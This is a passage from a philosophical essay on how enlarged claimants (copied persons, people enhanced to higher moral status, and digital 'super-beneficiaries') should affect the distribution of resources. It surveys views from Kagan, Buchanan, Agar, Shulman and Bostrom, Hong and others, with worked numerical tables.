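The discount is also hard to confine to exact copies. If an identical run of Alice's life adds nothing, a run in which one pixel of her vision briefly changes shade can hardly add much. We would then need a measure of how similar two lives are, and some measures might count existing people with similar jobs and habits as partial duplicates. Kent thinks any sensible measure would treat all human lives today as completely different, though he is less sure about the lives of two worker ants. He warns that arguments for counting some people as partial duplicates could be thinly disguised attempts to dehumanize unpopular groups.

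Cleo's copies would not stay identical for long. In *New in Draft*, one Shriya goes to work in a laboratory while the other raises their child, and their memories and skills soon differ. Schwitzgebel suggests that the death of a day-old duplicate is much less tragic than an ordinary death, and that a duplicate's death becomes more serious as the two lives diverge. He also describes Robin Hanson's idea of people who make a thousand copies of themselves to think over a decision, after which the copies cease to exist. If the loss depends on divergence, ending those copies may be nearly harmless. A distributor could likewise give little weight to copies that Cleo made that morning and planned to reabsorb by evening.

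But how much duplicates differ may not be all that matters. Schwitzgebel considers two duplicates who separated twenty years ago and have lived almost identical lives since. If one dies, that duplicate's spouse has lost a particular person, and the survival of a near-perfect match does not undo the loss.

Discounting similar lives could help with Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion. If lives barely worth living are all drab in much the same way, a huge number of them might add little value. But Kent observes that the same reasoning slightly strengthens the case for feeding Nozick's monster, because humans resemble one another and there is only one monster.

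## A person enhanced to a higher moral status

Dividing strengthens Cleo's claim by adding people to it. Her claim could also grow while she remained one person if her moral status rose, so that her interests counted for more even though they were no stronger. Shulman and Bostrom call a being with superhuman moral status a "super-patient". Philosophers disagree about whether such a being is possible. If it is, a treatment that vastly improved Cleo's reasoning might turn her into one.

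### One pain at two weights

Ann and Cleo have migraines that feel exactly the same, each of which lowers its sufferer's welfare by 10 points, and there is only one painkiller. If Ann's moral status is 1 and Cleo's is 5, relieving Ann has a moral value of 10 and relieving Cleo has a value of 50. Relieving Cleo therefore matters as much as relieving five ordinary people with the same migraine.

Now suppose that both have a status of 1, but an enlarged brain makes Cleo's migraine five times as bad, at 50 points. Relieving it still has a value of 50, but now she is suffering more than Ann.

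A distributor who multiplies each person's welfare by their status and maximizes the sum responds to a higher *k* and a higher status in the same way. Among the hundred people with a hundred units, Cleo gets 20.16 units whether she raises her *k* or her status to 5, but the two changes have very different effects on welfare.

| What rises from 1 to 5 | Cleo's units | Cleo's welfare | The others' loss | Total welfare |
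|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| her *k* | 20.16 | 22.45 | 10.10 | 111.36 |
| her status | 20.16 | 4.49 | 10.10 | 93.39 |

Cleo gains 3.49 points from her higher status, and her neighbours lose 10.10. A total utilitarian, who gives equal interests equal weight, would leave her with one unit. Someone who believes in her higher status will accept the neighbours' loss, because they count her 3.49 points as 17.45.

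If all hundred people rise to a status of 5, each still gets one unit and has one point of welfare, whereas everybody gained when they all tripled their *k* for free. A race for status gives the group no extra welfare, so any welfare that people sacrifice to take part in it is wasted.

### Status that rises with capacity

In *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, Shelly Kagan argues that moral status comes in degrees. The features that make a being matter morally come in degrees, and unless something prevents it, we should expect a being with more of them to count for more. On this view, people count for more than dogs, dogs count for more than fish, and a being whose capacities far exceeded ours would count for more than we do. Kagan finds this last implication humbling but not unacceptable. He contrasts his view with unitarianism, on which similar interests have equal weight whoever has them.

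Kagan's essay summarises his book *How to Count Animals, more or less*, which also argues from the distribution of welfare. A mouse presumably has much less welfare than most people, so a prioritarian who gives mice and people the same status should often help the mouse first. Jeff Sebo explains in his 2019 review that Kagan finds this implausible and concludes that people have stronger distributive claims than animals.

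The same adjustment would work against us if we met a being of higher status, because that being could have the strongest claim even if it were already the best off. Under logarithmic priority, Cleo's *k* made no difference to her share. But if the distributor multiplies the logarithm of each person's welfare by their status, she gets 4.81 units with a status of 5. Giving priority to the worse off therefore protects her neighbours less against higher status than against greater capacity.

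Kagan counts a being's capacities for welfare and agency among the grounds of its moral status, so an enlarged capacity for welfare could count twice. With *k* = 3 and unchanged status, Cleo gets 8.33 units under total utilitarianism. If her status also tripled and the distributor multiplied the two factors, she would get 45.

Sebo accepts unitarianism and the consequences that Kagan finds implausible. He would favour a human over a mouse when the human has more welfare at stake, but would not give that welfare extra weight. He distrusts the intuitions behind Kagan's argument, because people underestimate animals' capacities and would have to change much of how they live if animals mattered more. This is a good reason to doubt that humans deserve extra weight, but it doesn't show that status could never vary, and people have just as obvious a motive to deny that anything could rank above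 them.

Using status to rank outcomes, as Kagan does, also has odd results. If everyone's status rose from 1 to 5 but their welfare stayed the same, the weighted total would rise from 100 to 500. If they were all in agony, the same change would make the world five times as bad, even though nobody felt worse. Kagan could say that the weights apply only to conflicts between beings whose status is already fixed, but he would then need another way to compare outcomes in which their status differs.

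### A threshold that all persons meet

In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), Allen Buchanan defends a view that would protect Cleo's neighbours. He assumes that everyone who has the characteristics sufficient for being a person has the same moral status. These characteristics include practical rationality, which is the capacity to act on reasons, and the ability to hold others to account and to answer to them. Someone who has enough of these capacities is a person, and having more of them does not raise their moral status. On this view, a treatment that improved Cleo's reasoning would make her an enhanced person but would not give her a higher status than other persons.

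The threshold explains why a brilliant person's life doesn't matter more than a dull person's. Eric Schwitzgebel similarly observes in *Superhuman Moral Standing* that we don't usually think people with intense joys and sorrows deserve more consideration than people with an even temperament. Perhaps both groups have enough of whatever matters, in which case a superhuman with far more of it would be our equal.

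If extra capacity can raise a being from a sheep's moral status to ours, those who think that capacity beyond ours makes no further difference need to explain why. Kagan finds it hard to see what could be so special about the range in which normal humans fall.

One answer is that accountability changes how we may treat a being. We can give a person reasons, so we ought to reason with them, whereas we might steer a sheep. Someone who reasons ten times as well is still someone we ought to reason with, so no new kind of treatment becomes appropriate. This is the best defence of the threshold, because it explains why one capacity matters so much.

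David DeGrazia doubts that the line is so sharp. A trained dog is slightly accountable, since we can expect it not to bite family friends. Enhanced beings who hardly ever reasoned badly or acted against their better judgement might see as large a gap between themselves and us as we see between ourselves and dogs. He concludes that they would have about as much reason to rank themselves above persons as persons have to rank themselves above animals. Wilson (2012) objects in *Persons, post-persons and thresholds* that DeGrazia's argument presupposes that Buchanan is wrong to assume equality among persons. The objection is fair, but the equality of the people we know doesn't establish that the assumption holds for beings unlike any of them. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons* goes further than DeGrazia by arguing that anyone who bases status on respect for persons is committed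 to a higher threshold for the radically enhanced.

Another defence is that persons already have the greatest possible protection, because it is always wrong to sacrifice one. Jeff McMahan replies that this protection is very strong but not absolute. It might be permissible to sacrifice a few workers at a nuclear power station if nothing else would stop the reactor from destroying a town. A being of higher status could therefore have stronger protection than ours. To use invented figures, if saving 10,000 lives could justify killing an ordinary person, it might take a million to justify killing such a being.

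In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?*, Nicholas Agar (2012) explains how humans can have equal moral status even if a higher status is possible. He distinguishes strong thresholds, above which no improvement affects status, from weak ones, above which moderate improvements don't affect it but larger ones can. A language school might put students with quite different levels of Spanish in the same intermediate class and still have an advanced class. Similarly, all ordinary people could have the same moral status, and a being far beyond the human range could have a higher one.

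Kagan reaches a similar view by asking which moral rules suit agents with limited knowledge and motivation. If there were too many levels of status, we would keep assigning beings to the wrong ones. He therefore expects about half a dozen levels at most, with all normal adult humans on one of them, and says we might add a few more if we met superior beings. His reason for ignoring small differences is practical, whereas Buchanan regards even very large differences above the threshold as irrelevant in principle.

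Any system of levels of moral status puts two nearly identical beings on opposite sides of a line. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* responds that crossing a threshold should raise a being's status moderately rather than radically. That makes the line easier to accept, but it gives less support to a sharp division between persons and everything else.

On balance, the equality of ordinary people is good evidence that small improvements don't raise moral status, but weak evidence about enormous ones, because nobody has met a being that different from us.

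### A status that nobody can describe

Buchanan's remaining challenge is that nobody has said what a higher moral status would be based on. Cleo might read a twenty-volume dictionary in minutes, but that seems to make her impressive without making her pain matter more.

Agar thinks we should expect this difficulty if status depends on a cognitive capacity. Someone who really understands Gödel's incompleteness theorem can work through the key steps of the proof, not merely repeat that arithmetic is incomplete. He argues that a being that really understood the reasoning on which a higher status depended could likewise do that reasoning, at least haltingly, and so would already have the status. Schwitzgebel similarly suggests that there might be some morally important property that we lack and can't conceive of, just as a sea turtle can't understand cryptocurrency.

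These arguments explain why we might fail to describe a higher moral status even if one exists. They are not evidence that one exists, because we would be equally unable to describe one that didn't.

Agar argues by induction that the levels of moral status are unlikely to stop with us. He lists three levels, for rocks, sentient animals such as sheep, and persons, and there is no known limit to improvements in practical reasoning. He also argues that sincere beings who reason far better than we do would probably recognise a higher status, and that we should trust their judgement as a moderately good student of mathematics trusts a much better one.

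Three cases (rocks, sheep and persons) are very few for an induction, and rocks contribute little because they have no interests to weigh. Only the step from sheep to persons remains, and unitarians deny that it is a step in status. *Will cognitive enhancement create post-persons?* also questions how much induction can tell us here. We might instead defer to enhanced beings, but they would have a personal interest in the answer. They might be sincere and still biased, as Sebo suspects humans are when they rank themselves above fish. Others can check a mathematician's claim by following the proof, but Ann would have to take Cleo's word that one of Cleo's migraines matters as much as five of Ann's.

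### Whether it would be wrong to create post-persons

Although Agar thinks higher status is possible, he argues that we should not create "post-persons", his term for beings who have it. Their needs would take precedence over ours, and we can avoid creating those needs by not creating post-persons, which we have no obligation to create. His argument does not require the harm to be certain. He compares the case to climate change, where a moderate chance of a very bad outcome is reason enough to act.

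Agar assumes that post-persons would always treat the rest of us as morality requires, but worries that morality would then require sacrifices from us. At present, an emergency might justify killing a few people to save very many, but the prospect of benefits doesn't seem to. We don't allow lethal experiments on unwilling people, however useful the results might be. Agar calls such prospects "supreme opportunities" and sees two possible reasons why they don't justify sacrificing persons. One is that persons can reason, which would protect them whoever else existed. The other is that nobody involved has a higher status, in which case the protection would end when post-persons arrived.

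Agar prefers the second explanation because humans feed carrots to rabbits and experiment on rhesus monkeys to find treatments for human diseases. But it strangely implies that if Cleo enhanced herself overnight, a hospital forbidden to experiment on Ann on Monday could do so on Tuesday for Cleo's benefit, even though nothing about Ann had changed. The experiments on monkeys are also a poor guide to what is permissible, since a unitarian would reject many of them. Even Kagan, who ranks people above animals, calls our treatment of animals a moral horror, and he thinks superior beings would have strong duties to us. Agar may still be right that ordinary people would lose some protection, but he hasn't shown that they would have as little as laboratory monkeys.

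Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, agrees with Agar that post-persons may be possible but doubts that creating them would be wrong. Agar predicts that ordinary people would receive little compensation, because monkeys get few of the benefits of research done on them. Douglas points out that humans often mistreat monkeys, whereas Agar stipulates that post-persons never mistreat us, so the relevant comparison is a world in which humans did everything they owed to animals. If morality demands generous compensation, animals might be no worse off in that world than in a world without humans.

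Douglas adds that even uncompensated harms might be worth causing. He imagines a godlike observer who can introduce persons into a world containing only other animals. The animals would be worse off, but many of the persons would have rich and fulfilling lives. If it would be permissible to create them, it might be permissible to create post-persons for the same reason. This argument will persuade a total utilitarian, but not someone who thinks we have no reason to create happy beings. It also depends on how good the new lives would be, so it would not apply to Cleo if her status rose but her life went no better.

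### Raising one's own status

Douglas thinks the case for enhancement may be stronger if existing people become post-persons, provided that they survive the change. They would benefit because sacrificing them would be harder to justify. But much of this benefit comes at other people's expense. If either Ann or Cleo must die to save a town, protecting Cleo because of her status means that Ann dies.

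None of these views makes status depend on whether a being set out to acquire its capacities. Kagan imagines a supervitamin that turns a golden retriever into a person who writes poetry and discusses its summer plans. He would give the enhanced dog the same status as us. If Cleo took something comparable on purpose, the effect on her status would depend on how much she changed.

| View of status | After a small improvement | After an enormous improvement |
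|---|---|---|
| a smooth scale | a slight rise | a large rise |
| Kagan's few broad levels | no rise | a rise, if there is a level above ours |
| Buchanan's threshold | no rise | no rise |
| Agar's weak thresholds | no rise | probably a rise |
| Schwitzgebel's possible routes | no rise | perhaps, if she becomes different in kind |
| Sebo's unitarianism | no rise | no rise, though her interests may become stronger |

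If moral status rises on a smooth scale, even learning to reason a little better would raise a person's status. If it comes in broad levels, an improvement that fell just short of the next level would gain Cleo nothing, while a slightly larger one might gain her a great deal. Someone just below the next level would then have a strong reason to enhance themselves further, or to pretend that they had.

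Another feature of Kagan's account would reduce the advantage of enhancing first. He thinks a being's status is somewhat higher if it could reach a higher status in future, or could have had one if things had gone differently. So if the same treatment were available to Cleo's neighbours, they would gain some status without taking it. How much they gained would depend on how much weight Kagan gives to mere possibilities.

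Once Cleo has a higher status, a distributor who ignores it because she acquired it deliberately treats her as a being she no longer is. Anyone who wants to protect her neighbours would therefore have to object before the treatment, as Agar does. But his remark that we have no obligation to create post-persons fits beings who don't yet exist better than it fits Cleo, who already exists and may want the treatment to understand more. If Buchanan is right, the treatment wouldn't raise her status, so forbidding it to prevent such a rise would deprive her of that understanding and protect nobody.

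## Digital minds built to benefit more than humans

Someone who builds a new mind can choose its capacity to benefit in advance, whereas Cleo has to alter a mind that already exists. Shulman and Bostrom argue that engineers will eventually be able to build conscious computer minds that get far more welfare out of resources than humans do. They call such minds super-beneficiaries because they think "utility monster" is a potentially offensive name for beings who may just have great needs or very good lives. Their argument needs only digital minds with the same moral status as humans, not super-patients, whose moral status is superhuman.

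Whether any current computer system has welfare is disputed. Mogensen, Saad and Butlin point out in *Digital Minds* that some theories of consciousness rule out conscious computers, others allow them, and many leave the question open. Philosophers also disagree about whether welfare requires consciousness. Arguments about super-beneficiaries therefore concern what we would owe to digital minds if they had welfare.

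### Nine routes to superhuman welfare

Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways in which digital minds could get more welfare from resources than humans do:

- cheap reproduction: anyone with spare hardware can copy a finished mind almost at once, so a small population could soon outnumber humanity
- a low cost of living: a digital mind needs no food, housing or medicine, and virtual goods tend to be cheaper than physical ones
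- pleasure beyond the human range: an engineered mind might feel pleasures as intense as the worst torture is painful
- easily satisfied preferences: a mind might want nothing except for someone to press a certain red button once
- faster running speeds
- more of life spent in pleasant states
- stronger preferences
- more knowledge, friendship, achievement and other objective goods
- a more efficient size of mind

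Pleasure beyond the human range is among the more speculative of these, and Shulman and Bostrom support it with an evolutionary argument. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, whereas no single meal or mating improves them nearly as much. Natural selection would therefore tend to make the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures, but an engineer designing a digital mind would not have to keep that imbalance.

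Mathers (2022), in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, doubts that one mind's greatest pleasure can be more intense than another's, because it is hard to explain what such a difference would consist of. A reader replied with the example of two brains that differ only in how sensitive some of their pain-causing neurons are. Given the same injury, the more sensitive brain would presumably feel worse pain. The example makes differences in intensity seem possible, but it doesn't establish how many times worse the pain is, which a total utilitarian needs to know.

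The mind with the red button would need almost no resources to be satisfied for life. Some desire theorists would exclude such a preference from welfare, as they exclude an obsession with counting blades of grass. Shulman and Bostrom reply that engineers could also meet stricter requirements, by building a digital mind that wants love, knowledge and achievement, finds them in virtual reality, enjoys them and approves of wanting them.

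According to Mathers, a mind that never tires of one good may never move on to others. A hedonist would not object, but such a life might be worse than ours on an objective list theory that values balance.

Shulman and Bostrom think it fairly safe to expect that at least one of the nine routes will work, because the routes suit different theories of welfare. But all nine depend on digital minds having welfare, so if they don't, none will work.

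### Outweighed by one mind or by many

Mathers objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate two ways in which digital minds could outweigh humans. They define a super-beneficiary as an individual, but the first route they list is reproducing easily. If a million digital minds each get one point of welfare from one unit of resources, they have a million points in total, but none of them converts resources into welfare more efficiently than an ordinary human. Mathers concedes that the passage may just be in the wrong place.

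It matters whether digital minds would outweigh us through their numbers or because each benefits more than a human. As with the cherry pie, the complaint that one individual should not outweigh everyone else does not apply to a million minds with ordinary claims. Mogensen and colleagues separate the two possibilities, treating the ease of copying as a reason to expect a population explosion and speed as one way for an individual to benefit more than we do.

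Still, easy reproduction matters when each mind also needs few resources. Suppose a digital mind lives as well as a human on a hundredth of the resources a human uses, but has no use for more. Alone, it can claim only that hundredth. Copying can produce a hundred such minds, which can together claim as much as a human uses and get a hundred times as much welfare from it. They form what Ponthiere called a collective utility monster.

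Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, projects that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050. Shiller counts systems by observable traits such as stable goals, a coherent personality and general intelligence. These systems are candidates for moral concern, but Shiller does not assume that they have welfare.

Shulman and Bostrom add that many digital minds might have short lives, because an owner could delete an outdated mind and immediately run a newer one on the same hardware. If dying young is a serious loss for a mind that could have lived a long time, a mind facing deletion has an especially strong claim to the resources that would keep it running.

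### A universal income

Shulman and Bostrom argue that principles much more widely held than utilitarianism already lead to trouble, so people who reject utilitarianism may still be affected, even if property rights protect what they already own. Many people believe that public payments should not discriminate, that everyone should have an equal vote, and that people should be free to have children.

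Their example is a universal income that a government pays because AI has taken most jobs. If digital minds have as strong a claim to it as humans do and can copy themselves freely, equal payments will soon fall below what a human needs to live. If the government instead tries to give everyone equal benefits, most of the money goes to the minds that are cheapest to support, because the money that feeds a human for a day might run a digital mind for a year.

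Mathers replies that fair treatment does not require equal payments. Many countries pay disabled people benefits that others do not receive, and few people consider this unfair. A government could likewise pay humans more because they need more.

The strength of this reply depends on the number of digital minds. Suppose a government has 200 units to distribute, each of its 100 humans needs one unit to survive, and each digital mind needs a hundredth of a unit.

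| Digital minds | Equal payment to each | Units needed for everyone to survive |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 0.2 | 109 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 200 |
| 100,000 | 0.002 | 1,100 |

With 900 digital minds, equal payments would starve the humans, but payments according to need would keep everyone alive and leave 91 units to spare. Mathers is right about that case. With 100,000, the government cannot meet everyone's needs, and a unit that keeps one human alive would keep a hundred digital minds running. The government then has to favour humans over digital minds with equal status and equal need, or limit copying before there are that many. Shulman and Bostrom expect some combination of the two to be necessary. Even with limits on copying, a digital majority with equal votes could control the government and rewrite the tax and property laws.

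One possible justification for favouring humans is that communities may put their own members first, as states do when they spend more on their own citizens than on poorer foreigners. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that digital minds might work among us as administrators, advisers and assistants, and that we could have closer ties to them than to human strangers on the other side of the world. They also warn that people once defended racial oppression with similar claims about putting their own kind first.

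### Three allocations

Shulman and Bostrom then compare three ways a world with super-beneficiaries might divide its resources. The table shows the value of each as a fraction of the best possible outcome, assuming that a super-beneficiary gets a thousand times as much welfare as a human from each unit of resources.

| Allocation | Score for a total utilitarian | Score from an ordinary human standpoint |
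|---|---|---|
| everything to humans | 0.001 | 1 |
| everything to super-beneficiaries | 1 | 0 |
| 99.99% to super-beneficiaries, 0.01% to humans | 0.9999 | 0.9 or more |

The third allocation is nearly the best by both standards. If the alternative is a struggle in which one side ends up with everything, this compromise is better by the human standard unless humans have more than a 90 per cent chance of winning. It is better by the utilitarian standard unless super-beneficiaries have more than a 99.99 per cent chance. Shulman and Bostrom would therefore try to make the first two outcomes less likely and the third more likely. They would also prioritize preventing anyone from mass-producing misery, because almost every moral view condemns that and humans can flourish without it.

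They give little argument for 0.9. Mathers takes the idea to be that digital minds would make the world so rich that 0.01 per cent of its resources could give every human a very high standard of living, and more resources would then add little to human welfare. This requires returns to diminish very steeply. If human welfare rose with the square root of resources, 0.01 per cent of the resources would give humans only 1 per cent of the welfare they could get from all of them. If it rose with the logarithm, the figure would reach 90 per cent only if the total resources per person were 10⁴⁰ times the amount at which welfare is zero. The claim is much easier to defend if human welfare levels off at some point. But as Mathers notes, Bostrom suggested in an earlier paper that new technology might let humans reach much higher levels of welfare by using a lot of resources.

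The compromise could appeal to humans even if 0.9 is far too high. Most people probably care mainly whether they, their families and their descendants would live well, and a tiny share of an enormous stock could be far more than humanity has today.

AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary, argues that leaving humans a tiny share still reveals utilitarians' priorities. It says that utilitarians forced to choose between human survival and a universe full of blissful AI systems would almost certainly choose the AI systems, and that nobody can control the future precisely enough to guarantee both. This is a fair criticism of anyone who is certain of total utilitarianism, since the table gives such a person a very small reason to take the last 0.01 per cent as well. It is less fair to Shulman and Bostrom, who offer the compromise partly because total utilitarianism might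 be false.

AI Frontiers proposes replacing utilitarianism with Eigenism, the view that we should care about others in proportion to how closely we are connected to them. This protects a parent's concern for a child, but it also implies that we should care more about a digital assistant we are close to than about a distant stranger. It also offers little protection to humans whom the decision-makers do not know.

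### Ten super-beneficiaries for every human

The three allocations concern beings who already exist, but we might also choose which beings to create. Hong (2024) argues in *Group prioritarianism* that most theories of welfare would then imply that we should replace humanity altogether. Hong supposes that the resources that sustain one happy human could instead sustain ten super-beneficiaries, each with a hundred times that human's welfare. If each replacement makes the world better, then replacing everyone in a world of a hundred humans also makes it better.

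The table follows this sequence, giving each human one point of welfare. The prioritarian column adds up the square roots of everyone's welfare.

| Population | Total welfare | Average welfare | Prioritarian value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 humans | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 99 humans and 10 super-beneficiaries | 1,099 | 10.1 | 199 |
| 1,000 super-beneficiaries | 100,000 | 100 | 10,000 |

Total and average utilitarians approve of every step. So do prioritarians, because the extra weight they give to the worse off reduces what each super-beneficiary adds, but not below what a human would add. Limiting how much one life can count, as Stroppa proposed, does not avoid this result. Even if welfare above the human maximum counted for nothing, there would still be ten good lives in place of one.

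On strong person-affecting views, an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. The first step therefore fails, because the ten super-beneficiaries would not otherwise have existed to be worse off. But these views do not favour keeping the human either. Hong argues that they must treat the two worlds as incomparable. If the worlds were equally good, making one super-beneficiary happier would create a world better than the original, although nobody in it would be better off than in the original.

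This refusal to compare causes serious problems in other cases. In an example that Hong takes from Parfit, if we exploit the environment, present people rise from 100 points to 110, and future people live at 50. If we conserve it, different people will exist in future, at 100. Most of us think that conserving is better, but a strong person-affecting view is incompatible with this judgment, because no particular person in the future would be better off. Weaker views, which count harm and benefit to particular people as only one consideration among several, can support conserving, but they can also support replacing humanity.

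### Priority for groups

Hong assumes that replacing humanity would be wrong, and looks for a theory based only on welfare that implies this. Group prioritarianism gives extra weight to worse-off groups, as ordinary prioritarianism does to worse-off individuals. It adds up the welfare within each group, transforms each total using a function with diminishing returns, and sums the results.

Hong argues that we already care about groups. If two equally well-off people apply for a job, we may think it does more good to hire the one whose group has suffered discrimination. Many people would also save a nature reserve that gives 100 polar bears five points of welfare each rather than build a shopping mall that gives 1,000 humans one point each, although the mall produces twice as much in total. A belief in justice or biodiversity can explain these reactions without group welfare, so they support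 the theory only modestly.

The division between humanity and the super-beneficiaries is calculated in the same way as the earlier one between Ann and Ben, with humanity in Ann's place and the super-beneficiaries, with a *k* of 1,000, in Ben's. The result depends almost entirely on how strong the priority is.

| Moral value of a group's total welfare *W* | Humanity's share of resources |
|---|---|
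| √*W* | 0.1% |
| log *W* | 50% |
| −1/*W* | 96.9% |

Hong works out the first two rows. He also notes that if super-beneficiaries were 10,000 times as efficient as humans, the square root would give humanity 0.01 per cent, the same share as in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise. The match is a coincidence, and the theory doesn't determine which row to use.

#### Which groups count

The theory becomes ordinary prioritarianism if each person is a separate group, and whatever theory we use to add up welfare within a group if everyone belongs to the same one. Hong suggests that a group should usually count when membership helps to explain a very large difference in welfare, as it would for humans and super-beneficiaries. He admits that he has no complete account, and says we should decide partly by asking which distributions seem right. This excludes silly groups, such as everyone with exactly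 Bob's level of welfare, but it also weakens the defence of humanity, because the theory gives little independent support to our belief that humans deserve a share if that belief helps to determine which groups count.

The super-beneficiaries may also form more than one group. Shulman and Bostrom expect some digital minds to differ from each other more than a human mind differs from a cat's. Under logarithmic priority, humanity gets half of everything if there is one group of super-beneficiaries, a third if there are two, and a hundredth if there are ninety-nine. A group could therefore enlarge its claim by dividing, as Cleo did. In reply to a related worry, Hong says that we cannot declare each new super-beneficiary a separate group, since we would have to treat each one in a completely different way socially. That makes it unlikely that every individual would count as a group, but it doesn't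 rule out a few dozen digital nations.

#### New groups and old histories

The theory would also seem to count the creation of groups as an improvement. Suppose a society with 1,000 points of welfare begins to oppress its bald members slightly, so that they become a separate group with 499 points while the others have 500. If we add the square roots of each group's welfare, the moral value of the society rises from 31.6 to 44.7, although nobody has gained anything. To avoid this result, Hong treats populations that contain different groups as incomparable. He accepts the implication that creating a group through oppression does not make the world worse either.

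Under this rule, a world with only humans cannot be ranked against one that also contains super-beneficiaries, so we have no reason to create them. But once super-beneficiaries exist alongside humans, sharing the world can be ranked against letting humans die out, and the theory ranks sharing higher.

Past welfare also counts. If ancient Egyptians had a golden age, that is a reason to give a chocolate bar to a non-Egyptian instead of an equally well-off Egyptian today. Hong considers this sensitivity to history an advantage because it can explain reparations to groups that are no longer worse off than others.

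#### The few and the masses

Hong worries most about an objection involving a handful of very well-off royals and an astronomically large population whose lives are barely worth living. The larger group has more total welfare because of its size. If we give strong enough priority to the group with the lower total, we should add one mediocre life to the royal family instead of doubling the welfare of everyone in the larger group.

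This does not happen with the square root or the logarithm, as long as the new royal adds less welfare than the existing royals have in total. Under the logarithm, doubling any group's welfare is worth the same, and adding the new royal less than doubles the royals' total. The problem arises with stronger priorities such as −1/*W*, the same ones that would give humanity more than half of the resources. The theory can therefore protect a modest share for humans without neglecting the masses, but not a large share.

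Hong considers a measure of group welfare that counts extra people for less as a group grows, but it has its own difficulties. He also observes that humans are the few compared with insects but would be the masses compared with super-beneficiaries. A rule that always favoured the few, or always favoured the masses, would leave us with nothing in one of the two comparisons.

### What experts expect

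Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including digital minds researchers, AI researchers and policy experts, professional forecasters, philosophers and cognitive scientists. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked participants to consider only those with at least roughly human capacity for welfare. Assuming that the first digital mind was a machine-learning system created by 2040, participants estimated what proportion of all digital welfare would come, ten years after its creation, from minds with more than 1,000 times a typical human's capacity for welfare.

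The most common answer was zero. The median was 7.5 per cent, but a minority gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to 23.1 per cent. Sceptics doubted that anyone could build such minds within ten years or would have a commercial reason to. Some suspected that welfare grows more slowly than computing power, and others questioned whether "1,000 times human capacity" means anything. As reasons for higher estimates, participants mentioned faster hardware, the absence of any known upper limit on welfare, and the possibility that utilitarians would build super-beneficiaries on purpose.

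Super-beneficiaries could be very rare even if the median is correct. If each had 1,000 times human capacity, all other digital minds had human capacity, and all fared equally well relative to their capacities, one super-beneficiary among about 12,000 minds would supply 7.5 per cent of the welfare, and one in a thousand would supply half.

Participants were much more confident about the numbers of digital minds. Their median estimate was that digital minds together would match the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of the first one. They therefore took being outweighed by many digital minds more seriously than being outweighed by one, which makes Mathers's distinction important in practice. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who consider digital minds likely or important. If so, doubts about super-beneficiaries may be more common among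 experts in general.

### Whether recent books understate the conclusion

Humans could lose their priority even without super-beneficiaries. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) begin with the common idea that we owe a being concern in proportion to its capacity for pleasure and pain. There are about 10¹⁹ insects. If each has a millionth of a human's capacity, their combined capacity equals that of ten trillion humans, over a thousand times the actual human population. Someone who bases rights on the capacity for conscious deliberation faces a similar problem if AI systems come to deliberate as well as we do.

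Their essay reviews three recent books that, in their view, come close to such conclusions but stop short of them. In *The Edge of Sentience*, Jonathan Birch argues that we should take proportionate precautions against causing suffering to any being that might be able to feel it, and leaves citizens' panels to decide what is proportionate. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that human panels will almost certainly favour humans. If a panel's seats reflected each species' numbers, its capacity for feeling and the probability that it feels anything, insects might have a hundred representatives for every one that humans have.

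Jeff Sebo goes further in *The Moral Circle*, suggesting that humans might one day have to live mainly in the service of other beings. For now, he recommends policies that help both humans and nonhumans, and thinks we are still permitted to meet our own needs. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong ask why this is permitted if the interests of other beings greatly outweigh ours. Sebo's answer is that our species is still learning and must look after itself to be able to help others later. This reasoning makes his near-term advice consistent with his principles, but it justifies human priority only temporarily.

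The charge is weaker against the anthropologist Webb Keane, whose *Animals, Robots, Gods* describes how different cultures treat animals and machines. Keane never commits to a principle that would displace humans, so he isn't retreating from one when he warns against moral reformers.

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong argue only that certain common principles, if accepted, would radically reduce the priority of human interests. One of them is tempted to accept that result, while the other would rather revise the principles, as Hong does when he treats the wrongness of replacing humanity as fixed. Revising a principle because it has an unacceptable consequence is ordinary in ethics, but here, as in the dispute about moral status, the people judging have a stake in the answer.

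## Rules made now for beings who could enlarge themselves

People who expect to meet beings with stronger claims than their own might adopt a rule in advance that no one gets a larger share because they enlarged themselves. Cleo would then keep her one unit however high she raised her *k*. The rule's authority over her depends on whether it is a basic moral truth, a policy adopted for its effects, or an agreement.

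If the rule is a basic truth, it applied to Cleo before anyone wrote it down. But if part of the stock will spoil by evening and only Cleo, since her enlargement, can digest it, refusing her would help nobody and seems merely spiteful. The rule looks wise when people would otherwise ruin years of their lives to get ahead of each other, and pointless when enlargement is free and nobody else loses by it. Its appeal depends so much on the circumstances that it probably rests on a more basic principle. The luck egalitarians' responsibility test is a better candidate for a basic truth, but it also gives no larger share to a neighbour who was born with *k* = 3.

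### Refusing before and refusing after

The rule makes more sense as a policy, but then it is hard to keep. When Cleo loses 5 points by training, a distributor who wants the greatest total has a reason to announce a refusal before she trains and a reason to go back on it afterwards.

The economists Kydland and Prescott showed how general this problem is in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). Suppose a government doesn't want houses in a flood plain. If people were sure that it would never build dams or levees there, they would live elsewhere. But they know that once the houses are standing, protecting them will be the government's best choice, so they build there and the government then builds the dams. Officials can get this bad result even if they have the right goal, understand exactly how their policies work and care about the distant future, because people decide where to live by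 predicting what officials will do.

A simplified version of the mathematics has one earlier choice, *x*, which people make in expectation of a later policy, *π*. Let *S* be total welfare. Officials who wait until people have chosen treat *x* as fixed and look for the policy at which ∂*S*/∂*π* = 0. The best plan made in advance satisfies a different condition:

∂*S*/∂*π* + (∂*S*/∂*x*)(d*x*/d*π*) = 0

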